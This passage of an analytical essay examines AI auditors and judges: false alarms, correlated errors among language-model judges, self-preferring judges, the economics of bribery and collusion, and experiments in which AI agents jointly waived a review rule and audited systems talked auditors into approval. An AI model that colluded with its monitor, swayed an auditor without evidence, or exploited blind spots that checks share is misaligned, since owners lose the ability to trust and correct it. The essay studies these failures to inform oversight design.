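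An error that an auditor seems to have invented may be real. In one trial on a single paper, the model reported six errors that nobody had planted, and Parekh and colleagues did not establish whether they were genuine. They cite Lovering and colleagues (2025), who found that most of the unplanted errors that models flagged were real. A test with planted errors can therefore overstate an auditor's false alarm rate unless someone checks the extra findings.

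When an auditor invents a fault in good work during training, the false alarm may teach the system being trained to avoid the behaviour that had succeeded. An auditor that misses faked work instead lets the system keep a reward it did not earn.

Suppose that an auditor starts to invent a fault in a share *g* of its audits, whatever the system did. Its detection probability and false alarm rate both rise:

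*d*′ = *d* + *g*(1 − *d*)

*f*′ = *f* + *g*(1 − *f*)

The difference between the rates at which the auditor condemns fakes and real successes shrinks to (1 − *g*)(*d* − *f*). If *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0 and *g* = 0.2, the auditor now condemns 68% of fakes instead of 60%, because it invents findings against some fakes it would otherwise have passed. It also condemns 20% of real successes, so the difference falls from 0.60 to 0.48. An owner who counts only the fakes condemned would think the auditor had improved.

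More frequent audits can make up for missed fakes, but not for false alarms. If honest work succeeds 60% of the time, and the owner audits and punishes just enough to deter tampering, the false alarms in this example lower an honest system's average from 0.60 to 0.51 points.

Invented faults are easier to catch than missed ones, because a reader can compare an invented quotation with the source but doesn't know where to look for a fault the auditor missed. Parekh and colleagues recommend that a program search the document for every phrase an auditor reports, which would have rejected the squirrel and the toaster. This check works less well when an auditor attaches an invented interpretation to a real quotation, or claims that an agent never ran a test, which can be checked only against a complete log.

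### Grading the same papers with a second judge

The grading of *Into the Unknown* suggests that an owner learns little about an auditor's errors by asking it to judge the same work again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times, and all four verdicts agreed on 90% of the criteria. Only 21 papers passed the integrity review, which checks, among other things, whether the reported numbers and methods match the agent's files.

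Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of these papers with the same instructions, criteria and scoring code. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Opus 5.5 passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed, so the two judges agreed on 22 of the 30 verdicts. Given how many papers each passed, they would have agreed on about 17 by chance, which makes kappa about 0.39 by the formula above. Each judge was far more consistent with itself, giving the same answer on at least 93% of criteria when it graded a paper again.

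The number of passes doubled although the judges differed much less on individual criteria. Opus 5.5's average failure rate on the integrity criteria was only 5.4 percentage points lower, but a paper must pass all of its criteria, and there are about 18. If the criteria were independent, raising the chance of passing each one from 90% to 95% would raise the share of papers that pass from 15% to 40%.

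Part of the difference might come from a judge's preference for models by its own maker.

| Maker of the audited agent | Papers | Criteria failed by GPT-6 Astra | Criteria failed by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards all three groups, and most of all towards Anthropic's agents. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, though the pattern is consistent with favouritism. Both judges ranked the groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents best. The judges ran in different software with different access to files, so even a significant result could not be attributed solely to who made the judges. Nobody reviewed the 438 individual disagreements, so it is unknown which judge was right more often.

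Two judges can agree and still overlook the same material, and related models may also share errors. *Into the Unknown* has only about 2.4 criteria per paper on whether numbers can be traced. GPT-6 Astra rated the papers written by Opus 5.5 about as highly as those written by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checking program could certify only 14% of the numbers in the Opus 5.5 papers, compared with 63% in the GPT-5.6 Sol papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the Opus 5.5 papers had sound headline numbers and less traceable ones elsewhere.

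### When the audited system explains itself

An auditor that correctly identifies a problem may still reverse its judgment when the audited system replies. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal experiment that tested this with 150 invented cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In every case, one AI model, the actor, defended a decision with some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the policy.

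The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict. In one case, a model had passed its overall test but performed poorly for small businesses, and the auditor objected that the actor had not resolved this. The actor conceded the gap and proposed approval with a disclosure and further tests. In 12% of cases, replies like this moved the auditor from suspicion or rejection to approval, sometimes with caveats, although the actor supplied no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence reduced this to 4%. When the actor could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases.

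These figures are only suggestive. The post does not name the models, and it uses deliberately borderline cases, so the rates would probably be lower for clear violations. Even if the true rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases would produce no wrongful approvals about 4% of the time. The scoring also counts approval with caveats as a failure, though such approval might be reasonable in some borderline cases. And the experiment concerns explanations that the actor wrote for the auditor, so an auditor that reads a model's private reasoning might respond differently.

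The result bears on the idea of having an auditor record a verdict before reading the system's account, because this auditor did so and still gave way. Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor who first objected that a requirement lacked support should be allowed to approve only after receiving evidence for it, or after withdrawing the requirement and explaining why. Strange Loop Canon admits that this is strict, because a good argument can show that facts already on file meet the requirement. An owner could allow for that by requiring the auditor to name the fact it had overlooked, so that someone else could check it.

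## When the audit misses what the cheap measurement misses

An audit helps only with outcomes that the cheap measurement has passed. Suppose a power plant falls short on 1,000 days, and its meters reveal the shortfall on 900 of them. The system already earns no reward on those 900 days, so inspectors can help only on the other 100, which are fake positives. A team that clips a better meter to the outgoing line might recognise 950 of the 1,000 bad days but miss 50 of the 100 fakes, because on those 50 days the plant was reselling electricity it had bought. A second team uses cruder methods, inspecting the furnace and measuring the coal heap, and recognises only 800 of the 1,000 bad days. But its mistakes are independent of the meters' mistakes, so it exposes about 80 of the 100 fakes.

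The less accurate team is the better audit, and an owner who tested both teams on a mixture of all the bad days would hire the wrong one. The detection probability *d* counts only fakes, so it is 0.5 for the first team and 0.8 for the second. (Collusion can leave the same pattern of passes, though a colluding auditor knows what it is passing.)

### How often both checks miss

The overlap between two checks depends on their correlation. For yes-or-no variables, the usual measure is the phi coefficient, *φ*. It is 0 when a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 when both always miss the same cases. If the cheap measurement misses a share *m* of all failures and the audit misses a share *a*, then

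*φ* = [P(both miss) − *ma*] / √(*m*(1 − *m*)*a*(1 − *a*))

and therefore

P(both miss) = *ma* + *φ*√(*m*(1 − *m*)*a*(1 − *a*))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the excess. If each check misses 10% of failures, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09*φ*.

| Correlation *φ* | Failures that both miss, per 1,000 | Detection probability *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
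| 0.2 | 28 | 0.72 |
| 0.39 | 45 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The value 0.39 is the average correlation between AI judges in a panel described below. A given cheap measurement and audit could be more or less correlated than that, but 0.39 is enough to change an owner's plans. In the earlier deterrence example, it raises the required audit rate to 3.5%, from 2.1% with independent checks.

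Improving the cheap measurement can make the audit look worse. If better meters miss only 5% of failures while *a* and *φ* stay the same, the failures that both checks miss fall from 45 to about 30 per 1,000. But *d* also falls, from 0.55 to 0.39, because the meters now catch many of the fakes that the inspectors would have caught.

### Training against both checks

These figures describe the failures a system produces before training has responded to the checks. At *φ* = 0.39, both checks catch 845 of the 1,000 failures, the cheap measurement alone catches 55, the audit alone catches 55, and neither catches 45. The 900 that the cheap measurement catches earn nothing. The 55 that only the audit catches earn a point on most days and a penalty on the days when inspectors come. The 45 that both checks miss always earn the full point.

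Training therefore discourages every kind of failure except the kind that both checks miss, as in the earlier drift towards resale. If training removes four-fifths of the fakes that the audit can catch, 45 of the 56 remaining fakes pass any audit, and *d* falls from 0.55 to 0.20.

Reducing the share of failures that both the audit and the cheap measurement miss still helps. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the system happens to try, so a system may never find a blind spot that covers one failure in a thousand but is very likely to find one that covers 45 in a thousand. This argument is based on how training works, while the studies below mostly measure shared errors in finished models.

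### How alike the errors of AI models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

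An auditor that solves a problem itself and compares answers passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose it errs on half of the questions that the audited system gets wrong. If the two gave the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both missed, the auditor would miss about 17% of the system's errors. If they did so on 60% of those questions, it would miss 30%.

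Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes models' errors alike. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face questions, and sharing a base architecture added 8 points there. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. According to their regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors about 13 points more often than two average models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

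Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a more refined measure, which they call CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates the two kinds of agreement from the models' probabilities. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement *c*ₑ is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. If they give the right answer average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and every question has *n* options, then

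*c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1)

For two models that each average 0.8 on four-option questions, *c*ₑ is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is 0.28. Unlike phi, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If it continues, AI auditors will make mistakes more like those of the systems they audit, while owners rely more on AI auditors as human auditors fall behind.

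### Judges that favour models like themselves

Shared errors also distort the scores that AI judges give. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key, using 8,707 questions that the models also answered in multiple-choice form. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models are also more similar to good judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model scored 51%.

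Kim and colleagues found the same tendency when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, but it understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. If an audited system becomes more accurate than its auditor, the auditor may therefore start to raise more false alarms while still approving the mistakes they share.

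### Nine judges worth two votes

A natural response is to hire several judges and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven makers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli recorded which judges were wrong on each item and found an average phi of 0.391 between pairs. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

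*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

The average error of nine such judges thus varies as much as the average error of 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and no number of judges can be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best judge alone was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, according to Kohli's simulation. On two further sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though an owner would need correct labels to know which judge was best. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than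 one if their errors had been independent.

Part of this could reflect ambiguous sentences on which the human majority was unreliable. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli's measure of shared difficulty, based on human disagreement, explained only 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%.

The effective number describes how steady an average is, but an owner cannot use it to work out how often every judge will miss the same failure. Phi and the individual miss rates determine the overlap exactly for two checks, but with three or more, miss rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all of them miss together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of failure and three checks. In the first arrangement, all three checks miss one kind, and each also misses one of the remaining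 kinds, a different one for each check. In the second, every check catches one kind, and a different pair of checks misses each of the other three. Each check misses half of all failures in both arrangements, and each pair has a correlation of zero. But all three checks miss the same failure a quarter of the time in the first arrangement and never in the second.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves this point in general and gives a real example. All 67 models in a pool got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, a rate of 5.2%, while estimates based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote among the models could have solved these 17 problems, because none of them had the right answer.

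### What averaging can remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse judges that give numerical scores. In their simplest model, each judge's error is the sum of a part *c* that all the judges share and a part *u* of its own. The average of *J* judges then has an error variance of

Var(*c*) + Var(*u*) / *J*

If the shared part of a judge's error has a variance of 0.4 and the individual part 0.6, a single judge's error has a variance of 1. Averaging nine judges reduces the variance to 0.47, but no number of judges can reduce it below 0.4.

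Disagreement among judges comes only from their individual errors, so it gives no warning of the errors they share. If every judge gives a report two extra points for sounding confident, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether confident reports really are two points better. Similarly, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that if two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one of them must be wrong, but their agreement does not show that either is right.

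Errors that judges share do more harm when a system searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab consider a generator that writes *K* answers and submits the one with the highest average score across judges. If large errors are rare enough, the chosen answer's expected score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*), where *v* is the variance of the average error. This limit excludes any error that affects every answer to a question equally. Going from 2 answers to 32 multiplies the limit by 2.2. Adding judges lowers *v*, but not below the variance of the error they share.

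In their experiment with real models, five judges chose among 32 answers that a small language model had written to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging their judgments selected a correct answer on 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, and no more complex weighting clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the size of the benefit could be quite different with a better model.

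### A biased way to measure shared error

Measuring the correlation between judges' errors requires knowing the truth. In practice, researchers often treat the scores of one stronger judge as the truth and subtract them from everyone else's. Afrin and Shihab show that this biases the result. Whenever the stronger judge scores an answer too low, every other judge appears to have scored it too high, so the stronger judge's mistakes look like errors that all the others share. If each judge's error has variance *σ*² and true correlation *ρ* with the others, and the stronger judge makes independent errors with variance *τ*², the estimated correlation is

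(*ρσ*² + *τ*²) / (*σ*² + *τ*²)

If *τ*² is half as large as *σ*², nine judges with completely independent errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33 and be worth about 2.5 votes. A finding of "two effective votes" could therefore come entirely from the reference judge's errors. If the reference judge instead shares the panel's mistakes, the subtraction removes them and the panel looks more independent than it is.

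Kohli's reference labels came from 100 people per item, which should limit this problem. One part of Kim and colleagues' study is more exposed to it. They compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions with human ratings. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Any error in a human rating would raise that correlation.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two reference sources whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Subtracting one reference from the first judge's score and the other from the second judge's removes the false correlation. They consider this most credible when the references work in different ways, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge. Two AI references may not be reliable enough. The pair that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems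 and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the two references tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

### How many true labels a judge can save

An owner who cannot trust an AI judge's verdicts can still use them to stretch a small number of true labels. The judge checks many outcomes, people establish the truth about a random few of them, and the owner corrects the judge's average by its average error on those few. The resulting estimate of the system's success rate has no systematic bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how many true labels this can save. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the method makes each true label worth at most

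1 / (1 − *r*²)

labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth at most 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 at most 5.3.

Their main theorem shows that if a judge is right no more often than the audited system succeeds, *r*² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed. If a system succeeds 90% of the time and its judge is right 88% of the time, an owner who would need 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce that number to 250 at best.

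A judge can agree closely with the truth without reducing the number of audits needed, since a judge that approves everything is right whenever the system succeeds. In tests on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found that judges cut the number of audits by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. They expect larger reductions where checking an outcome is much easier than achieving it. That probably includes rerunning a program to see whether it works, but probably not judging a research plan.

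### Where independence can come from

Several inexpensive ways of making judges differ have little effect on their shared errors.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges from different makers | Phi of 0.389, against about 0.436 for the same maker (Kohli) |
| New wording, label order or randomness | 2.15 to 2.17 votes, against 2.18 (Kohli) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.94 votes (Kohli) |
| Weighting judges by accuracy, or by estimated error rates | Closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting (Kohli) |

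The three most highly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different makers. Chen measured 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, and found the same small advantage from using different makers. Correlations were 0.46 between makers and 0.53 within them on a mixture of subjects, and 0.38 and 0.40 on a harder test. An owner who chooses an auditor from another company therefore gains only a little independence.

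It seems more useful to choose models by how their errors actually overlap. Chen reports that a group of models with a low error correlation outperformed a group of similar quality with a high one. Differences that arise early in training may matter more than later ones. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that reward models differing before their final training stage made a better ensemble than those differing only in that stage, though every member still missed some failures. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on data labelled by weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and found that the stronger model gained more when its errors were less like the labeller's. This held after they controlled for the difference in accuracy, although the correlation shrank from −0.85 to −0.35.

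Adding people may provide more independence than adding models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That estimate is probably too high, because the method draws each label at random from all 100 annotators and so can't detect habits that particular people share. The annotators also came from the group whose majority defined the right answer.

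Nearly all of these results come from tasks with a short list of possible answers. Errors may overlap more or less in tasks without one, such as inspecting a power plant or reviewing an agent's code. Multiple-choice questions can hide shared failures, since one of many models may guess the right option. When Chen gave the models graduate-level science questions without the options, they all failed on the same 12.7% of the questions. Apart from the limited search in Afrin and Shihab's experiment, nobody had optimised the answers to fool the judges, so the correlations may understate the overlap after training.

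These studies also gave the judges in each panel the same material, so they don't measure how much an owner gains by giving an auditor different evidence. Lv and colleagues' auditor caught more failed tasks when it received execution records, but the comparison doesn't show whether its remaining errors fell on the same tasks as those of a cheap measurement. The case for different evidence is that a check can catch only the failures that appear in what it examines. A test suite and an AI reviewer who reads only the test results will both pass a program that fails on an untested input, but a reviewer who runs the program on a customer's real data might catch the failure.

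Physical checks can also miss what the cheap measurement misses. A clip-on meter does not detect resale, but measuring the coal heap can, because the heap shrinks only when the plant burns coal.

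## Auditors who cover for the system they check

An inspector who finds that a power plant's coal heap has not shrunk all month, but still reports that the plant is running well, is colluding. She has found the fault and hides it to the benefit of the system she checks. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion in AI models in much the same way, as a monitor recognising a misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable.

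Some auditors arrange not to find anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) studies deals in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring him. *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* (Cont) quotes a sociologist's account of safety inspectors who telephoned before their visits so that they would not see practices they would have to report. These inspectors have no finding to suppress, so they do not collude by the definition above. The difference matters to the owner because a reward for truthful reports has no effect on an inspector who has made sure she has nothing to report.

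### Telling a cover-up from a mistake

Changing what an inspector gains from a pass can help show whether she missed a fault or hid it. An inspector who cannot recognise an idle generator will miss it whatever her bonus depends on, but one who is hiding it should start to report it once she no longer gains from hiding it. A better reward may also make an honest inspector look harder, though, so an improvement does not prove that she was lying before.

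The owner can also change the partner by giving the auditor the same evidence under the name of a plant she has no dealings with. Her effort should stay about the same. If she fails that plant but passes the one she knows, her verdict depends on something other than the evidence. This could still be an honest bias, like that of the AI judges that gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

Neither test directly shows what the inspector knew, so the owner can also look at her notes or ask her for a fact, such as the height of the coal heap, instead of a verdict. A mistaken inspector will usually give facts that fit her mistake, while a colluding one must either lie about the heap too or give a figure that contradicts her report.

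### The price of silence

The economic theory of collusion starts with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In Tirole (1985), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper behind a well-known 1986 model, the agent is a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal cannot base the worker's pay on quality, so the supervisor, a production engineer, reports how many parts in a sample are faulty. If the engineer and the worker cannot pay each other in secret, a flat wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, since she gains nothing by lying.

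Secret payments make the auditor useless in this example. She and the party she audits can agree on a good report and share whatever the principal would have taken away after a bad one. Tirole expects most such payments in practice to be favours rather than money.

The principal can respond by rewarding bad reports. Let *G* be what the agent loses if the report goes in, which is also the most he would pay to stop it. A secret payment usually loses value on the way, because the parties have to disguise it or pay in kind, so suppose that each dollar is worth *k* dollars to the supervisor, with *k* between 0 and 1. The best offer she can get is then worth *kG* to her. If she cares only about income, the report survives only if her reward *w* for making it satisfies

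*w* ≥ *kG*

Cont derives the same condition in a formal model, where the reward is *k* times the agent's gain from concealment.

Suppose a plant's operator would lose a $1,000 fee and pay a $20,000 penalty if a fake were exposed, so that *G* is $21,000. If the inspector receives only half the value of a bribe, the owner must offer her at least $10,500 per report. If he offers only $4,000, she will keep quiet for any bribe above $8,000. Having to pay the bribe still deters the operator somewhat, as a penalty would. But the owner doesn't learn of the fake, so he still treats it as a success, and an AI system trained on the inspector's verdict would receive the full reward for it.

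A heavier penalty makes the inspector's silence more valuable to the party being inspected. If the penalty rises to $40,000, the inspector's reward must rise to $20,500. Kofman and Lawarree conclude in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) that maximum deterrence is undesirable for this reason, even when the principal could impose unlimited punishments. This counts against combining rare audits with very heavy penalties, which seemed a cheap solution when the auditors were assumed to be honest.

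The owner must also pay inspectors who would never have taken a bribe, because he cannot tell which ones they are. If nine inspectors in ten are honest, ten reports cost him $105,000 in rewards, and only one of them depended on the money. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, weigh this expense against tolerating some collusion, which weakens deterrence.

Another solution in Cont's model is to leave the agent nothing to gain from a missing report. The agent wants to hide that he is highly productive, because a principal who knew this could pay him less for the same output. Suppose the supervisor learns something half of the time and bribes lose half their value. By Cont's formula, rewards are then worth paying only if what she learns is right more than 73% of the time. Below that, the best contract leaves a productive agent no better off when she reports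 nothing than when she reports that he is productive. A plant's owner could do something similar by paying only for days on which the inspector brings proof that the generator ran, but honest operators would go unpaid whenever she honestly failed to find proof.

### Evidence that an auditor can hide or invent

How much damage collusion does depends on what the auditor has to show for her verdict.

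| Evidence | What a colluding auditor can do | At the power plant |
|---|---|---|
| She can hide it but not forge it | Report that she found nothing | Leaves out a photograph of the cold furnace |
| She can forge it with the agent's help | Submit false proof | Files fuel receipts that the operator made up |
| Nobody can verify it | Report anything | Gives her opinion that the plant ran well |

Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model is the standard treatment of forgery with the agent's help. Cont compares all three cases and finds that the principal does best when the supervisor can only hide evidence, provided that her findings are sometimes mistaken. The principal does equally badly in the other two cases. Even so, a supervisor whose reports can't be verified is worthless in Cont's model only if bribes lose no value when they are transferred or her findings are very unreliable. For AI audits,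 a ledger that neither the auditor nor the audited system can write to would move the evidence from the second row of the table to the first.

*Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) finds that timing matters when nobody can verify the supervisor's reports. A supervisor who arrives after the agent has done his work can't change how hard he worked. She therefore makes whichever deal with him pays her best, regardless of what she saw, and the principal learns nothing from her report. The deal may also be extortion, in which she threatens a hard-working agent with a false report unless he pays.

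If the auditor is there before the work begins, the principal can reward both her and the agent when the project succeeds. She then wants the agent to work hard, and promises not to extort money from him because the threat would discourage him. When reports are verifiable, it makes no difference when she arrives.

This remedy needs a sign of success that everyone can see and that depends on the agent's effort. In AI training, the obvious candidate is the easy-to-take measurement, but rewarding the system and its auditor together for good results on it would give both a reason to hide faked results.

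### Threats instead of bribes

An agent can also silence an auditor by threatening to harm her. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider a monitor who sees whether an agent is corrupt and sends the principal a message that nobody can verify. The agent never sees the message, but he sees whether the principal investigates him. If the principal investigates after every complaint and at no other time, the agent can infer from an investigation that the monitor complained. He can threaten to retaliate severely if he is investigated, and if the threat works he never has to carry it out.

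The principal should therefore weaken the link between complaints and investigations by also investigating some agents nobody has complained about, and perhaps by ignoring some complaints. Suppose, in their set-up, that a plant inspector gains nothing by complaining but loses $10,000 if an investigation shows that she kept quiet about a fake. The operator threatens her with harm worth *R* dollars if there is an investigation.

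| Investigated after a complaint | Investigated after silence | Threat needed to silence her |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | $127 |
| 80% | 40% | $10,000 |
| 8% | 4% | $10,000 |

In the first row, silence is almost always safe, so a small threat is enough to keep her silent. In the second, silence protects her much less, and the operator would have to carry out his threat after 40% of her silences. The third row has the same effect on her choice as the second, because only the ratio of the two rates matters, but it requires a tenth as many investigations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise principals to first get monitors to complain and then increase investigations while keeping the ratio the same.

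The advice is expensive to follow because the owner ends up investigating many honest plants. The advice also has to allow for malicious monitors who enjoy getting honest agents into trouble, since any protection for whistleblowers protects them too. But an owner who acts on every complaint may see complaints stop and conclude that the plants are clean. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention eBay's early rating system, where 99.1% of feedback was positive because users feared retaliation.

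### What carries over to AI models

Three conditions could lead an AI auditor to cover for the system it checks, even though the auditor has no money to gain and the system may have nothing else to offer it.

Repeated dealings let people trust each other to return favours. Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions hold together, and sees this as one reason organisations use outside consultants and civil servants who move between posts. Repeated audits can build this kind of trust between AI models only if something carries over from one audit to the next, such as a shared chat history or further training.

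A shared reward can lead an auditor to cover for a system without a bribe. If a developer rewards the auditor whenever the audited system passes, the auditor has an incentive to overlook its failures. Human auditors paid by the plants they inspect are in a similar position.

An auditor that is a copy of the model it checks may protect that model without being offered favours or rewards, or even receiving a message from it, because the two have the same dispositions. Rivera and colleagues found that when models have been trained to excuse their own copies, correcting one known kind of cover-up reduces the other kinds but does not eliminate them.

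### Agents that waived a rule for each other

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests what happens to collusion between two AI agents when its original cause disappears. The experiments build on work by Shi and colleagues (2026), who found that agents checking each other's work broke their instructions together in 94% of runs without being told to.

In each episode, two agents examine separate Python functions for bugs. They then exchange two messages each, of at most 200 characters, and accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit in the messages, so rejecting is the only verdict that follows the rules. But an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, and another 10 when its partner's verdict matches the quality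 of its own, so accepting usually earns more points.

Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in the same episode twice, saved the history, and then resumed it several times with one thing changed. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
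|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for breaking the rule, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent's memory erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both agents' memory erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

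Pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted. The reward was needed to start the practice, but the agents' memory of it was enough to keep it going. When Cahyono erased one agent's memory after the reward stopped, that agent always rejected, while its partner continued to accept 56% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Erasing only part of both agents' memory often failed to stop the practice. GPT-6-Luna stopped accepting when it lost the earlier chat, but DeepSeek continued whichever part was missing.

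These results complicate testing an auditor by changing its incentives. An owner who stopped the reward and saw no change in DeepSeek's verdicts might conclude that the model was making an honest mistake. Comparing the model with a fresh copy would have given a better answer, because the fresh copy followed the rule.

The agents' conduct also differs from collusion as defined here. They knew that the required log was missing, but much of the work they accepted was correct, and they had found no fault in it. When Cahyono allowed complete logs through the channel and planted faulty work, agents that had been waiving the rule accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Tirole cites a human parallel from the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French organisations, in which supervisors sometimes used common sense and falsified information so that their workers could achieve adequate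 results. An owner who finds auditors waiving a rule should check whether it is possible to follow the rule.

Cahyono also tested whether the agents would lie to protect each other. After the verdicts, an outside auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. The agents with a history of waiving the rule answered truthfully all 60 times, although they had accepted the partner's work in 50 of those 60 verdicts. In another experiment, one agent admitted that two of its tests had failed and asked its partner to accept the work anyway. The partners came closest to a cover-up here, accepting wrong work in 2 of 27 cases, compared with none of 27 for fresh agents.

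This is encouraging for owners who ask auditors what evidence they received as well as what they concluded. However, Cahyono tested only one model and ten histories, and describes the result as exploratory. Even if the 60 answers were independent, they would not rule out a lie in about one answer in twenty. The partner also stood to lose only 10 points, and the agent answering would have lost nothing by telling the truth.

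Whether the practice persists may also depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, telling the agents that the reward had stopped nearly ended the practice, and both agents accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes, so slower pairs might give up the habit more easily.

### What separate checks cannot see

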